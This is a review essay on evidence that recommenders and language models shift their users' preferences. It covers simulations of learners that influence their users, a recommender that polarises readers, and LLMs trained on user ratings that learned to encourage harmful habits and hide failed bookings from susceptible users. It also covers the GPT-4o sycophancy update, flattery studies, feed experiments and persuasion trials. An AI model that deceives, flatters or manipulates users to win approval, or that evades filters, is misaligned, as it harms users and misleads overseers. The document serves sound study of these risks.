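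A person's own forecast could also anchor their later rating, since someone who has predicted 4 stars may want to be consistent. Chen and colleagues checked this with films that members had rated years earlier but now said they had not seen. The new forecasts could not have influenced the old ratings, yet the two still had a correlation of 0.67. Many other people had also rated these films, and the trained recommenders predicted the members' ratings as well as the members did, or better.

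Asking users to forecast their rating before they see the prediction is not a substitute for hiding predictions at random. If a user expects 3 stars, sees a prediction of 4 and then reports 3.5, the film may have been better than expected, rather than the prediction having raised the rating. Forecasts are also hard to collect. MovieLens members left 98.8% of the requests unanswered, and those who do answer may not be typical.

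## Systems that learned in training to change their users

The recommenders in the film-rating experiments did not learn from the way ratings followed their predictions, but a system trained on an agreement score could discover such an effect by itself. Researchers have mostly looked for this in simulations, since training a system to manipulate real people would be expensive and hard to defend ethically.

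### A wrong answer that makes the next question easier

Krueger and colleagues began with tasks that involve no users. They wanted tasks that any competent learner could master, because a recommender that doesn't exploit its simulated users may just be too weak a learner to do it. In the simplest task, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, and its score depends on its squared error. The best prediction for both is zero. But whenever the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round.

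Write σ² for the usual variance of the first number. The second number has a variance of 1. The expected error per round is then

- σ² + 1 if the program always predicts zero for both
- 0 + 1 + 0.25 if it always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number

The wrong prediction adds 0.25 to the error and removes σ², so it lowers the error whenever σ² is more than 0.25. If σ² is 1, the error falls from 2 to 1.25. The wrong prediction is like a poor recommendation that makes the user easier to predict next time.

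Ordinary training almost never led to the trick, because each update reduces the error of the current round, and the wrong prediction only increases that error. The result changed when Krueger and colleagues kept the same score but added population-based training, which copies the best-scoring learners over the worst. Large populations often ended up making the wrong prediction. A learner that happens to predict above 0.5 has an easier first number to predict by the time the method compares scores, so the method copies it. Larger populations are more likely to contain such a learner, and frequent comparisons give it more chances to spread.

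A second test shows that a system is not necessarily safe even when every part of its training is limited to the present round. In this test, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. Krueger and colleagues set the program to count only its current reward, so it should never cooperate. Population-based training produced cooperation anyway, even when it compared the programs after every round. Their explanation is that a program cooperating now probably also cooperated in the previous round and is now collecting the reward for it. Cooperation is therefore correlated with high scores, so selection favors programs that cooperate.

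Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, sometimes made the same mistake without a population. In 10 of 30 runs it settled into cooperating most of the time, although the researchers first had to give it a favourable starting position.

### Where rotating the learners helped

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy they call context swapping. They run several copies of the environment and move every learner to a different copy after each round. If a learner sacrifices accuracy in one round for a later benefit, that benefit goes to the next learner in that copy, so the first learner gains no advantage when the method compares scores.

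In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with a comparison after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With Q-learning, no run ended with mostly cooperative behaviour.

The remedy failed in the simulated news service, which has ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers become more interested in whatever topic the recommender puts at the top, and those who like what they see visit more often. With population-based training, rotation did not significantly change how fast or how far readers' interests drifted. Without population-based training, rotation mainly made the recommenders learn less well. Krueger and colleagues think the copies of the simulation become different from one another, so a recommender moved to a new copy has readers for whom a different behaviour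 is best. A real platform that rotated recommenders between groups of users would have this problem from the start, because the groups would already differ.

The news result has other limits. Selection increased the drift among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate but reduced it among less accurate ones. The pattern also depended on the readership changing faster than individual interests did. After a few hundred rounds, a typical run had only one type of reader left, so some of the gain in accuracy may have come from the other types leaving. The readers were also simulated, so the drift consisted of changes to a table of click probabilities and to the mix of reader types.

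### A recommender that polarises its readers

In that news service, readers' interest in a topic grows whenever the recommender shows it, so the recommender can influence them without giving up clicks. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021), the recommender has to give up clicks at first, because it can make readers click more later only by first showing them articles they don't want.

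The recommender offers each simulated reader 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" reader starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Each article from the opposing side makes a partisan reader more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. They used Q-learning to train the recommender to maximise total clicks across the 30 articles.

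The trained recommender showed left-wing readers left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of the sequence, which revealed their leanings. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles for another quarter, even though few readers clicked them, and switched to left-wing articles for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. Centrist readers, whom it could not polarise in the simulation, got centrist articles. The recommender followed the same three phases with four kinds of partisan reader that were not in its training.

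A rough calculation gives the possible gain from changing the strong left reader. Thirty left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks on average. Suppose the recommender instead shows seven articles split between left and centre (1.75 clicks) and eight right-wing ones (0.8 clicks), and this raises the reader's chance of clicking to the 75% limit for the last fifteen (11.25 clicks). The total would be 13.8 clicks, a gain of 1.8, but the reader might not reach the limit.

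Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a much simpler recommender earned about as many clicks. It picked the first ten articles at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best. They find this worrying, because training kept arriving at the polarising strategy even though a harmless one was nearly as good. But it also means a platform in this situation would lose very few clicks by ruling out polarisation.

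To rule out exploitation, the platform would have to recognise it. Kasirzadeh and Evans say a recommender exploits its influence if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations didn't affect readers' later preferences. A researcher can test this in a simulation by turning the effect off and training again, but nobody can turn it off for real readers.

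### The objection that the simulations assume their result

The designers of both the news service and the polarisation simulation built in a way for the system to gain by changing the user, so neither example can show how real readers would respond. They do show that fairly ordinary learning methods can find such a strategy when it exists, without anyone intending it. This answers the objection that current algorithms are too simple to discover influence, but not the complaint, made on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021, that the gain would disappear among everything else that affects a person. Kasirzadeh and Evans gave their simulated readers no other influences, and list adding some as future work.

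The paper also treats preferences, opinions, beliefs and interests as the same thing. In the simulation, only behaviour changes, specifically the probability of a click. A real reader who clicks more left-wing articles after a week of right-wing ones might be angrier but still want and believe exactly what they did before.

### Language models trained on their users' ratings

A language model can affect people in many more ways than a system that chooses among three news sources. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a language model trains on ratings from its users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. To imitate thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons,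 the researchers trained the model on the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. They then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

They did this in four settings. The last column of the table classifies what changed in the simulated user.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do | What moved |
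|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit | Approval |
| Help with a booking | An apparently successful booking | Hide that the booking had failed | Belief |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | Leave out the drawbacks | Behaviour |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree even with extreme views | Approval |

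The original model behaved well apart from some of its advice on risky choices. But harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Models from another family, Gemma 2, also became much more harmful, including one more than three times as large as the original.

In the therapy setting, it is implausible that every user would reward encouragement of a bad habit, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their bad habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. At first, notes on each user described the susceptible ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, the model learned to identify susceptible users by that instead. When nothing distinguished the users at the start and the model had to rely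 on the conversation, it made more mistakes, giving harmful replies to 75% of susceptible users and 20% of the rest.

Average scores detect this poorly. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model did no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. Reading transcripts would not reliably catch it either, because a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including no susceptible users.

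Two remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples hardly reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, though it improved the test scores. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began talking customers out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter was much less likely to catch this behavior.

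Williams and colleagues call all this "feedback gaming". They avoid the word "tampering" because it suggests deeper and more lasting changes in people, such as to their preferences or values. Their choice seems right, because training used conversations of only one or two exchanges, so a change in the user that took weeks to affect their feedback could not have raised the score. The researchers also tried sequences of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to show whether a longer horizon makes the problem worse.

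The paper acknowledges that parts of its set-up are unrealistic, since the booking tool always fails and harmful choices lead to good experiences. It argues that a small minority of users who respond this way would be enough. This argument is convincing for the therapy setting, where the paper tested small minorities, but more speculative for advice on risky choices, where it didn't.

Williams and colleagues cite some support from an experiment with real people. In this experiment, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. The evaluators' beliefs changed in a direction that raised the score.

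### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the more detailed of the company's two accounts. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

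OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to replies in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI initially judged that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the problem because it sometimes favours agreeable replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Because they were introduced together, it is not possible to tell from OpenAI's account how much of the sycophancy came from the user feedback signal.

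User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went with the users' response. It later called this "the wrong call". The review could hardly correct problems that user approval had helped to cause in training, because it relied on the same kind of evidence.

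OpenAI's accounts don't show that users' preferences or beliefs changed. The company reported no measurements of either, and a few days would be a short time for a lasting shift. People already liked agreement, which is enough to explain what happened. The model changed to fit what its users approved of in the moment.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with flattery that people grow tired of, but not with flattery they come to like. Alice, whose assistant soothed her until she no longer cared about eating well, was also satisfied in the long term. The second account has a better safeguard, in which OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over concerns about behaviour even when users'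 responses look good.

### What flattering models do to people

Experiments with real participants can show whether a flattering model changes its users and whether they reward it for doing so. In the studies below, nobody trained a model on the participants' ratings, so no training selected for changes in the participants.

The largest published set is in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. Some got a version that endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and others got one that didn't. Those with the flattering version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

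Participants also trusted the flattering version more and were more eager to use it again. In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, they rated the quality of its replies 9% higher. A company that compared the two versions by user ratings would have picked the one that left people more sure of themselves and less inclined to reconcile.

The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a single reply. Online readers had judged the person in each dilemma to be in the wrong. Neither a warmer tone nor being told that a human had written the reply made a detectable difference to people's judgements. This suggests that labelling AI advice as such would not protect people.

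Thinking you were in the right is a belief. Willingness to apologise is closer to a preference, but it may just follow from that belief, since people who think they did nothing wrong see nothing to apologise for. Cheng and colleagues also compared two chatbots, so some of the gap may come from the critical version making people doubt themselves. They questioned people straight after the conversation or reply, so the results don't show how long the effects last.

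Users' approval can also differ between versions of a model even when no version changes their preferences detectably more often than the others. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy proposals, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly flattering, and one to be strongly flattering, while the fourth had no special instructions. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 82% of the time, the version with no special instructions 60%, and the strongly flattering version 9%.

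Participants liked the accuracy-first version least. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.78 lower than the ordinary version for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Yet with every version, people changed their opinions in 36% to 39% of discussions. Opinions about what governments or employers should do are preferences in the sense used here, so these rates measure preference change fairly directly.

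The versions influenced participants differently. Confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 4% with the ordinary one. The accuracy-first version also moved people further towards disagreeing with the proposals. Naveed and Fain cannot tell whether participants disliked the accuracy-first version's disagreement or its manner, because their instructions changed both.

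A version with extra flattery did not earn significantly higher ratings than the ordinary version, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on standard tests. If that holds more widely, training on approval may make a model agreeable and then do little to make it more so. But the GPT-4o update made an already agreeable model noticeably worse, which is a reason not to rely on this.

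A model can also strengthen people's beliefs without praising them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a person trying to work out a hidden rule for number sequences, who asks an AI system for examples. If the system picks examples that fit the person's guess instead of drawing them from the true rule, even a perfectly rational person becomes too confident, because every example seems to confirm the guess. In the paper's experiment, people who used an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident over three rounds. The effect was small and varied a lot between people, and it concerned their beliefs about what was true, not their preferences.

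### Longer use

Preferences are more likely to shift over weeks than in one sitting. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with a chatbot held twelve conversations over three weeks, many about doubtful plans such as ending a friendship. The finding in the title is a change in how people experience dealing with one another, which is closer to a preference shift than anything measured after a single chat. If human company becomes less satisfying, a chatbot will seem better by comparison, even if its replies have not improved.

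*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) draws on a four-week trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes every day. The researchers assigned personal topics to some and impersonal topics to others, and let the rest choose. According to the full title, emotional support from AI "shifts preferences even when it is not" chosen. Random assignment matters because people who seek out emotional support from a chatbot may already prefer it. But the trial used ordinary ChatGPT and did not compare flattering with unflattering versions, so it provides little evidence about the effects of flattery.

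*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) examines how people turn to chatbots with subjective questions about their own lives. Over three weeks, such use rose significantly among people with a flattering chatbot but not among those with a balanced one. This is weak evidence that flattery increases dependence, because a direct test found no difference between the two trends (p = 0.99).

The same paper compared a model's original replies with those of a version retrained by direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. People favoured the original replies when the researchers asked only for an immediate preference. The retrained version won more often when the researchers asked people to take self-discovery into account, though not significantly more than half the time. The replies were the same in both cases, so a developer's choice of question could decide which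 model gets the higher approval score.

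## Feed algorithms and political opinions in field experiments

Participants in the chatbot trials used a system for minutes or weeks. Social media companies have used feeds to select what people read for years, and they rely heavily on engagement to rank posts. To test whether feeds also change readers' opinions, researchers have run field experiments, which alter people's feeds during everyday use of the real product.

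### The experiment on X

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, reordered those posts, hid some of them and added posts from other accounts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's involvement.

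The researchers recruited American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. In all, 4,965 people completed both the before and after surveys. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The main analysis compares people by assigned feed whether or not they kept to it, so it probably understates the effects a little.

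Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one, so the study is effectively two experiments. Of the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, about half switched to the algorithmic feed and the rest stayed as they were. Of the 3,759 who started with the algorithmic feed, about half switched to the chronological one.

Switching the algorithm on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.25). It also moved an index of all the questions on policy and current politics by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size takes someone from the exact middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. Three groups of questions contributed to it:

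- Participants gave conservative policy issues higher priority, by 0.11 standard deviations (0.02 to 0.20).
- They were more inclined to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, by 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16).
- Their views on the war in Ukraine became more favourable to the Kremlin, by 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21).

Partisanship did not change, and neither did affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The combined estimate for the two was −0.004.

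Ranking crime or immigration above other issues expresses a preference, so the first result is evidence of a preference shift. The other two are harder to classify. Someone may reject the Trump investigations because they want Trump to win or because they have come to believe that the prosecutors broke the rules.

The effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to test such differences reliably.

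### Switching the algorithm off

People who switched the algorithm off did not move back in a liberal direction. On an index of political attitudes, they differed by only 0.02 standard deviations from people who kept the algorithm, and were, if anything, more conservative. A shortage of data can't easily explain this, since three times as many people took part in this half of the study as in the other. The table gives the raw results for all four groups, in per cent.

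| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities (average) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Called Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |

After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on looked much like those who had been using it all along. This is what one would expect if first exposure to the algorithm causes a lasting change in opinions.

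The asymmetry comes from comparing two different groups of people, not from switching the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. The groups were not formed at random. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and used X more. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to even out such differences, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits could still matter. For instance, people who like to be in control might both avoid algorithmic feeds and react differently when they get one.

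### The accounts people followed

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts because the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, whose posts they keep seeing after it is turned off.

Some participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts was one percentage point higher in the algorithmic feed. The feeds differed more in who wrote the posts. News organisations wrote 11.3% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 26.7% in the chronological one, while political activists wrote 27.3% and 21.5%, respectively.

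The researchers also collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed at the end of the experiment. People who had switched the algorithm on followed a larger number of conservative activists than people who hadn't, by 0.18 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.32), but not a larger number of liberal accounts. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed.

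The most direct evidence that the effect lasts comes from people who had switched the algorithm on. The extension recorded the chronological feeds they would have seen if they had switched back. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher in these feeds than in those of people who had stayed chronological throughout. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment, so switching back would not have restored the old feed.

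This evidence is good on what people would see in their feeds but weaker on what they think. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and fewer than a quarter of all participants had started with the chronological feed. The order of events is also uncertain. Following conservative activists may have changed people's opinions, but people whose opinions had already changed would also be more likely to follow them.

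### Null results on Facebook, Instagram and a copy of YouTube

Before this study, the best-known experiment on feed algorithms had found no significant effect on political attitudes or on polarisation, either on the issues or between the parties. During the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved consenting users of Facebook and Instagram from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. The users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends.

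Two related experiments changed Facebook feeds in other ways. One reduced content from like-minded sources, and the other removed reshared posts. Neither changed attitudes, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center podcast episode with Andrew Guess.

In *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* (2023), Dean Eckles, who worked for Facebook until 2017, looked at how small an effect these experiments could have detected. Eckles had expected effects on survey answers of 0.02 standard deviations or less, which the experiments could easily have missed. But the confidence intervals Eckles quotes extend only about 0.02 to 0.03 on either side of the estimate. An effect of 0.12, like the one on X, would have been obvious on any outcome measured that precisely.

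In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether YouTube's recommendations deserve their reputation for radicalising people. Across four studies, they recruited 8,883 Americans to watch real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage on a website they built to look like YouTube.

In the first three studies, each person began with one video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. A "balanced" system recommended two videos from each side, while a "slanted" one recommended three from the same side as the last video and one from the other. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one picked at random. The researchers surveyed people about a week beforehand and again immediately afterwards.

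The slanted system raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. Random clicking would have produced a change of about 12 points, so much of this may reflect which videos the system offered. Under the slanted system, moderates who began with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer in one study, and moderates who began with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less in another.

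Opinions on the two issues hardly changed. Most comparisons showed no significant effect, and the two exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, both in a conservative direction. In the fourth study, participants saw a fixed sequence of videos, and whether the videos became more extreme made no detectable difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that the burden of proof now lies with those who say algorithms polarise people.

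### Why the results differ

The most convincing explanation for the null result at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is that the experiment only switched the algorithm off. Switching it off on X had no effect either. Nobody has published a test that switches Facebook's algorithm on for people who had never used it, so the null result doesn't show whether the algorithm had already changed its users' opinions.

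The questions also differed. A measure of polarisation records how far apart people are, so it can stay the same when many people move in the same direction. If Gauthier and colleagues had measured only partisanship and polarisation, they too would have reported no effect. They suggest that views on current events change more easily than party loyalties.

Another suspicion concerns Meta's role. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a paper from the same project, explains that Meta and the research organisation NORC collected the data, while the lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis plan and the text. But Meta's involvement is not needed to explain the null result, since independent researchers also got a null result when they switched off the algorithm on X.

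Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 also had different users, content and owners, and none of these experiments can separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the direction of the switch.

The YouTube studies need another explanation, because they did expose people to a new algorithm. The exposure lasted about 23 minutes on average, compared with seven weeks on X, and the recommendations weren't based on a person's viewing history. People also couldn't build up a list of followed accounts. Liu and colleagues point out that many experiments have found persuasive effects after a minute or two, so short exposure doesn't guarantee a null result.

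Any effect in the YouTube studies may also have been close to the smallest they could detect. The first three could reliably detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. If opinions were spread evenly over that scale, the standard deviation would be 0.29, and an effect as large as the one on X would be about 0.035. The YouTube studies are therefore strong evidence against mass radicalisation in a single sitting, but much weaker evidence against a shift like the one on X.

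A later experiment shows that changing the feeds of long-term users of algorithmic feeds can change how they feel about the parties. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 9,386 Americans used a browser extension that could alter their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some kept the normal ranking, and the others got one of five alternatives, with changes such as promoting compassionate posts or adding reliable news. Averaged over all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings for the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points.

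This result fits the explanation based on followed accounts fairly well. A chronological feed contains posts from accounts the user already follows, while several of the alternative rankings added posts from other accounts. But the effect is very small, and the researchers found no significant change in empathy between the parties or in support for partisan violence.

### A sleep campaign that increased late-night viewing

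In the X experiment, the researchers measured how the feed changed its users but not how the users' responses changed the algorithm. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) gives evidence on the second effect from a field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. The experiment studied a campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep.

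For about a week in spring 2022, the platform ranked these videos higher for a random tenth of its users between 1 and 5 a.m. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second.

The reminders had the opposite of their intended effect. During the campaign, the first group used the app 14.75% more than the second between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign, although the platform was no longer boosting the videos.

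The recommendations also changed over those eight weeks. Games took up a 3.9% larger share of the first group's recommendations than of the second's, and anime a 2.5% larger share. The share for books was 2.4% smaller, and for cars 1.8% smaller. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity-related entertainment, so it had little data on whether they liked it, and that the campaign supplied that data. On this account, users' preferences stayed the same and the recommender became better at satisfying them.

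The main rival explanation is that the celebrity videos worked as advertisements and changed what people wanted. To test it, Luo and colleagues separated what the platform recommended from how often people watched the recommendations. Recommendations increased most for topics that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign. People also became more willing to watch what they were shown, but this happened across almost all topics. If the videos had worked as advertisements, willingness to watch should have increased more for topics related to celebrities.

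This makes simple advertising a less likely explanation, but some of the other evidence is weak. Games gained far more than celebrity entertainment itself, whose share grew by only 0.6% after the campaign. The theory also predicts that the recommender would learn most about people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates are consistent with this but too imprecise to establish it. Late-night use almost doubled among people who saw a reminder only because of the boost, which is a surprisingly large effect for one clip of under thirty seconds.

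The platform's data also cover only behaviour, so researchers can't use them to distinguish a preference that the recommender discovered from one that it helped to create, or to find out whether people were glad of the extra viewing. Luo and colleagues leave open how users' welfare was affected. The platform's central business metric is engagement, and the campaign succeeded by that measure even though it failed to get people to go to bed.

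### What an engagement score would record

On X, switching to the algorithmic feed raised users' engagement and changed their political opinions. A company that scored the two feeds by engagement would have recorded the switch as an improvement, and the score would not have shown that users' politics had changed.

A score for how well the feed matched users' tastes might have made the change even harder to see. A platform that infers tastes from the accounts people follow will count the newly followed activists as something its users wanted. It could avoid this by using the accounts people followed before they had the algorithmic feed as its baseline.

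Engagement doesn't reliably indicate whether people's opinions changed, or in which direction. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day while hostility between the parties fell. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by 0.37 and 0.20 minutes a day, so an engagement score would have favoured the new rankings on X and counted against them on the other two platforms. On Facebook in 2020, switching people to the chronological feed cut their time there by 21%, as Eckles reports, with no detectable change in their politics.

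These results also make it hard to argue that the shift in opinions on X caused the rise in engagement. The algorithm changed many things at once. More than half of the posts it showed came from entertainment accounts, and its posts averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. People may have used X more because it was more entertaining.

The experiment also doesn't show that X's system aimed to make anyone more conservative. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), suggests the shift may be a by-product of ranking by engagement, because the most engaging political posts on X then happened to be conservative. Gauthier and colleagues say the effects also depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. They cite earlier research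 that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company, so Musk's ownership can't be the whole explanation.

An influence incentive would exist only if shifting people's opinions made them more engaged. To test for one, researchers could show both groups the same posts from the same accounts after the seven weeks and compare how much they used the feed. If the people whose opinions had shifted used it more, training a system on engagement would reward it for shifting opinions.

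## Conversations with chatbots built to persuade

Persuasion trials, unlike the experiment on X, explicitly aim to change people's opinions. Researchers assign a chatbot a position, instruct it to persuade people, and compare opinions afterwards. The trials show how far one conversation can move people towards the model's position, which stays fixed.

### How far people move

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated a statement on one of 707 British political issues from 0 to 100, then discussed it with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned side. They could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges, or nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

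On average, people ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than the control group did. Among those who had disagreed with the statement at the start, the difference was 15.2 points. According to the version of the paper that *Science* accepted, a 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points more.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports similar trials around three national elections and a Massachusetts ballot question on legalising psychedelic drugs. The table gives differences on a scale from 0 to 100. For Canada and Poland, it covers only people whose chatbot had the standard instructions.

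| Experiment | People | Groups compared | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | Pro-Trump and pro-Harris chatbots | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Canada | 766 | Pro-Poilievre and pro-Carney chatbots | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Poland | 523 | Pro-Nawrocki and pro-Trzaskowski chatbots | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Massachusetts, moderate views | 193 | "Vote yes" and "vote no" chatbots | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
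| Massachusetts, strong opponents | 99 | "Vote yes" chatbot and control chat | 14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
| Massachusetts, strong supporters | 209 | "Vote no" chatbot and control chat | −5.6 (−8.9 to −2.3) |

The election experiments had no neutral group, so their figures show the difference between people whom two chatbots pushed in opposite directions. If the two American chatbots had equally large effects, each moved people by only about 1.4 points. That is much less than in the British experiments, most likely because Americans already had firm views on Trump and Harris. Most people in Massachusetts had probably thought less about psychedelics than about the candidates.

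### What made the models more persuasive

Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds 1.6 points. Giving the model personal information about the user added only 0.4 points, despite widespread worry about AI that tailors its arguments to each voter.

Later training mattered more. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two freely available Llama models. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps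 because their drafts were too similar to leave much choice.

The systems in earlier sections earned clicks or approval, whereas this procedure selected directly for opinion change.

Persuasiveness can also increase without such selection by researchers. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, a bigger gain than the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. They don't know what caused the gain because they couldn't see how OpenAI had changed the model's training.

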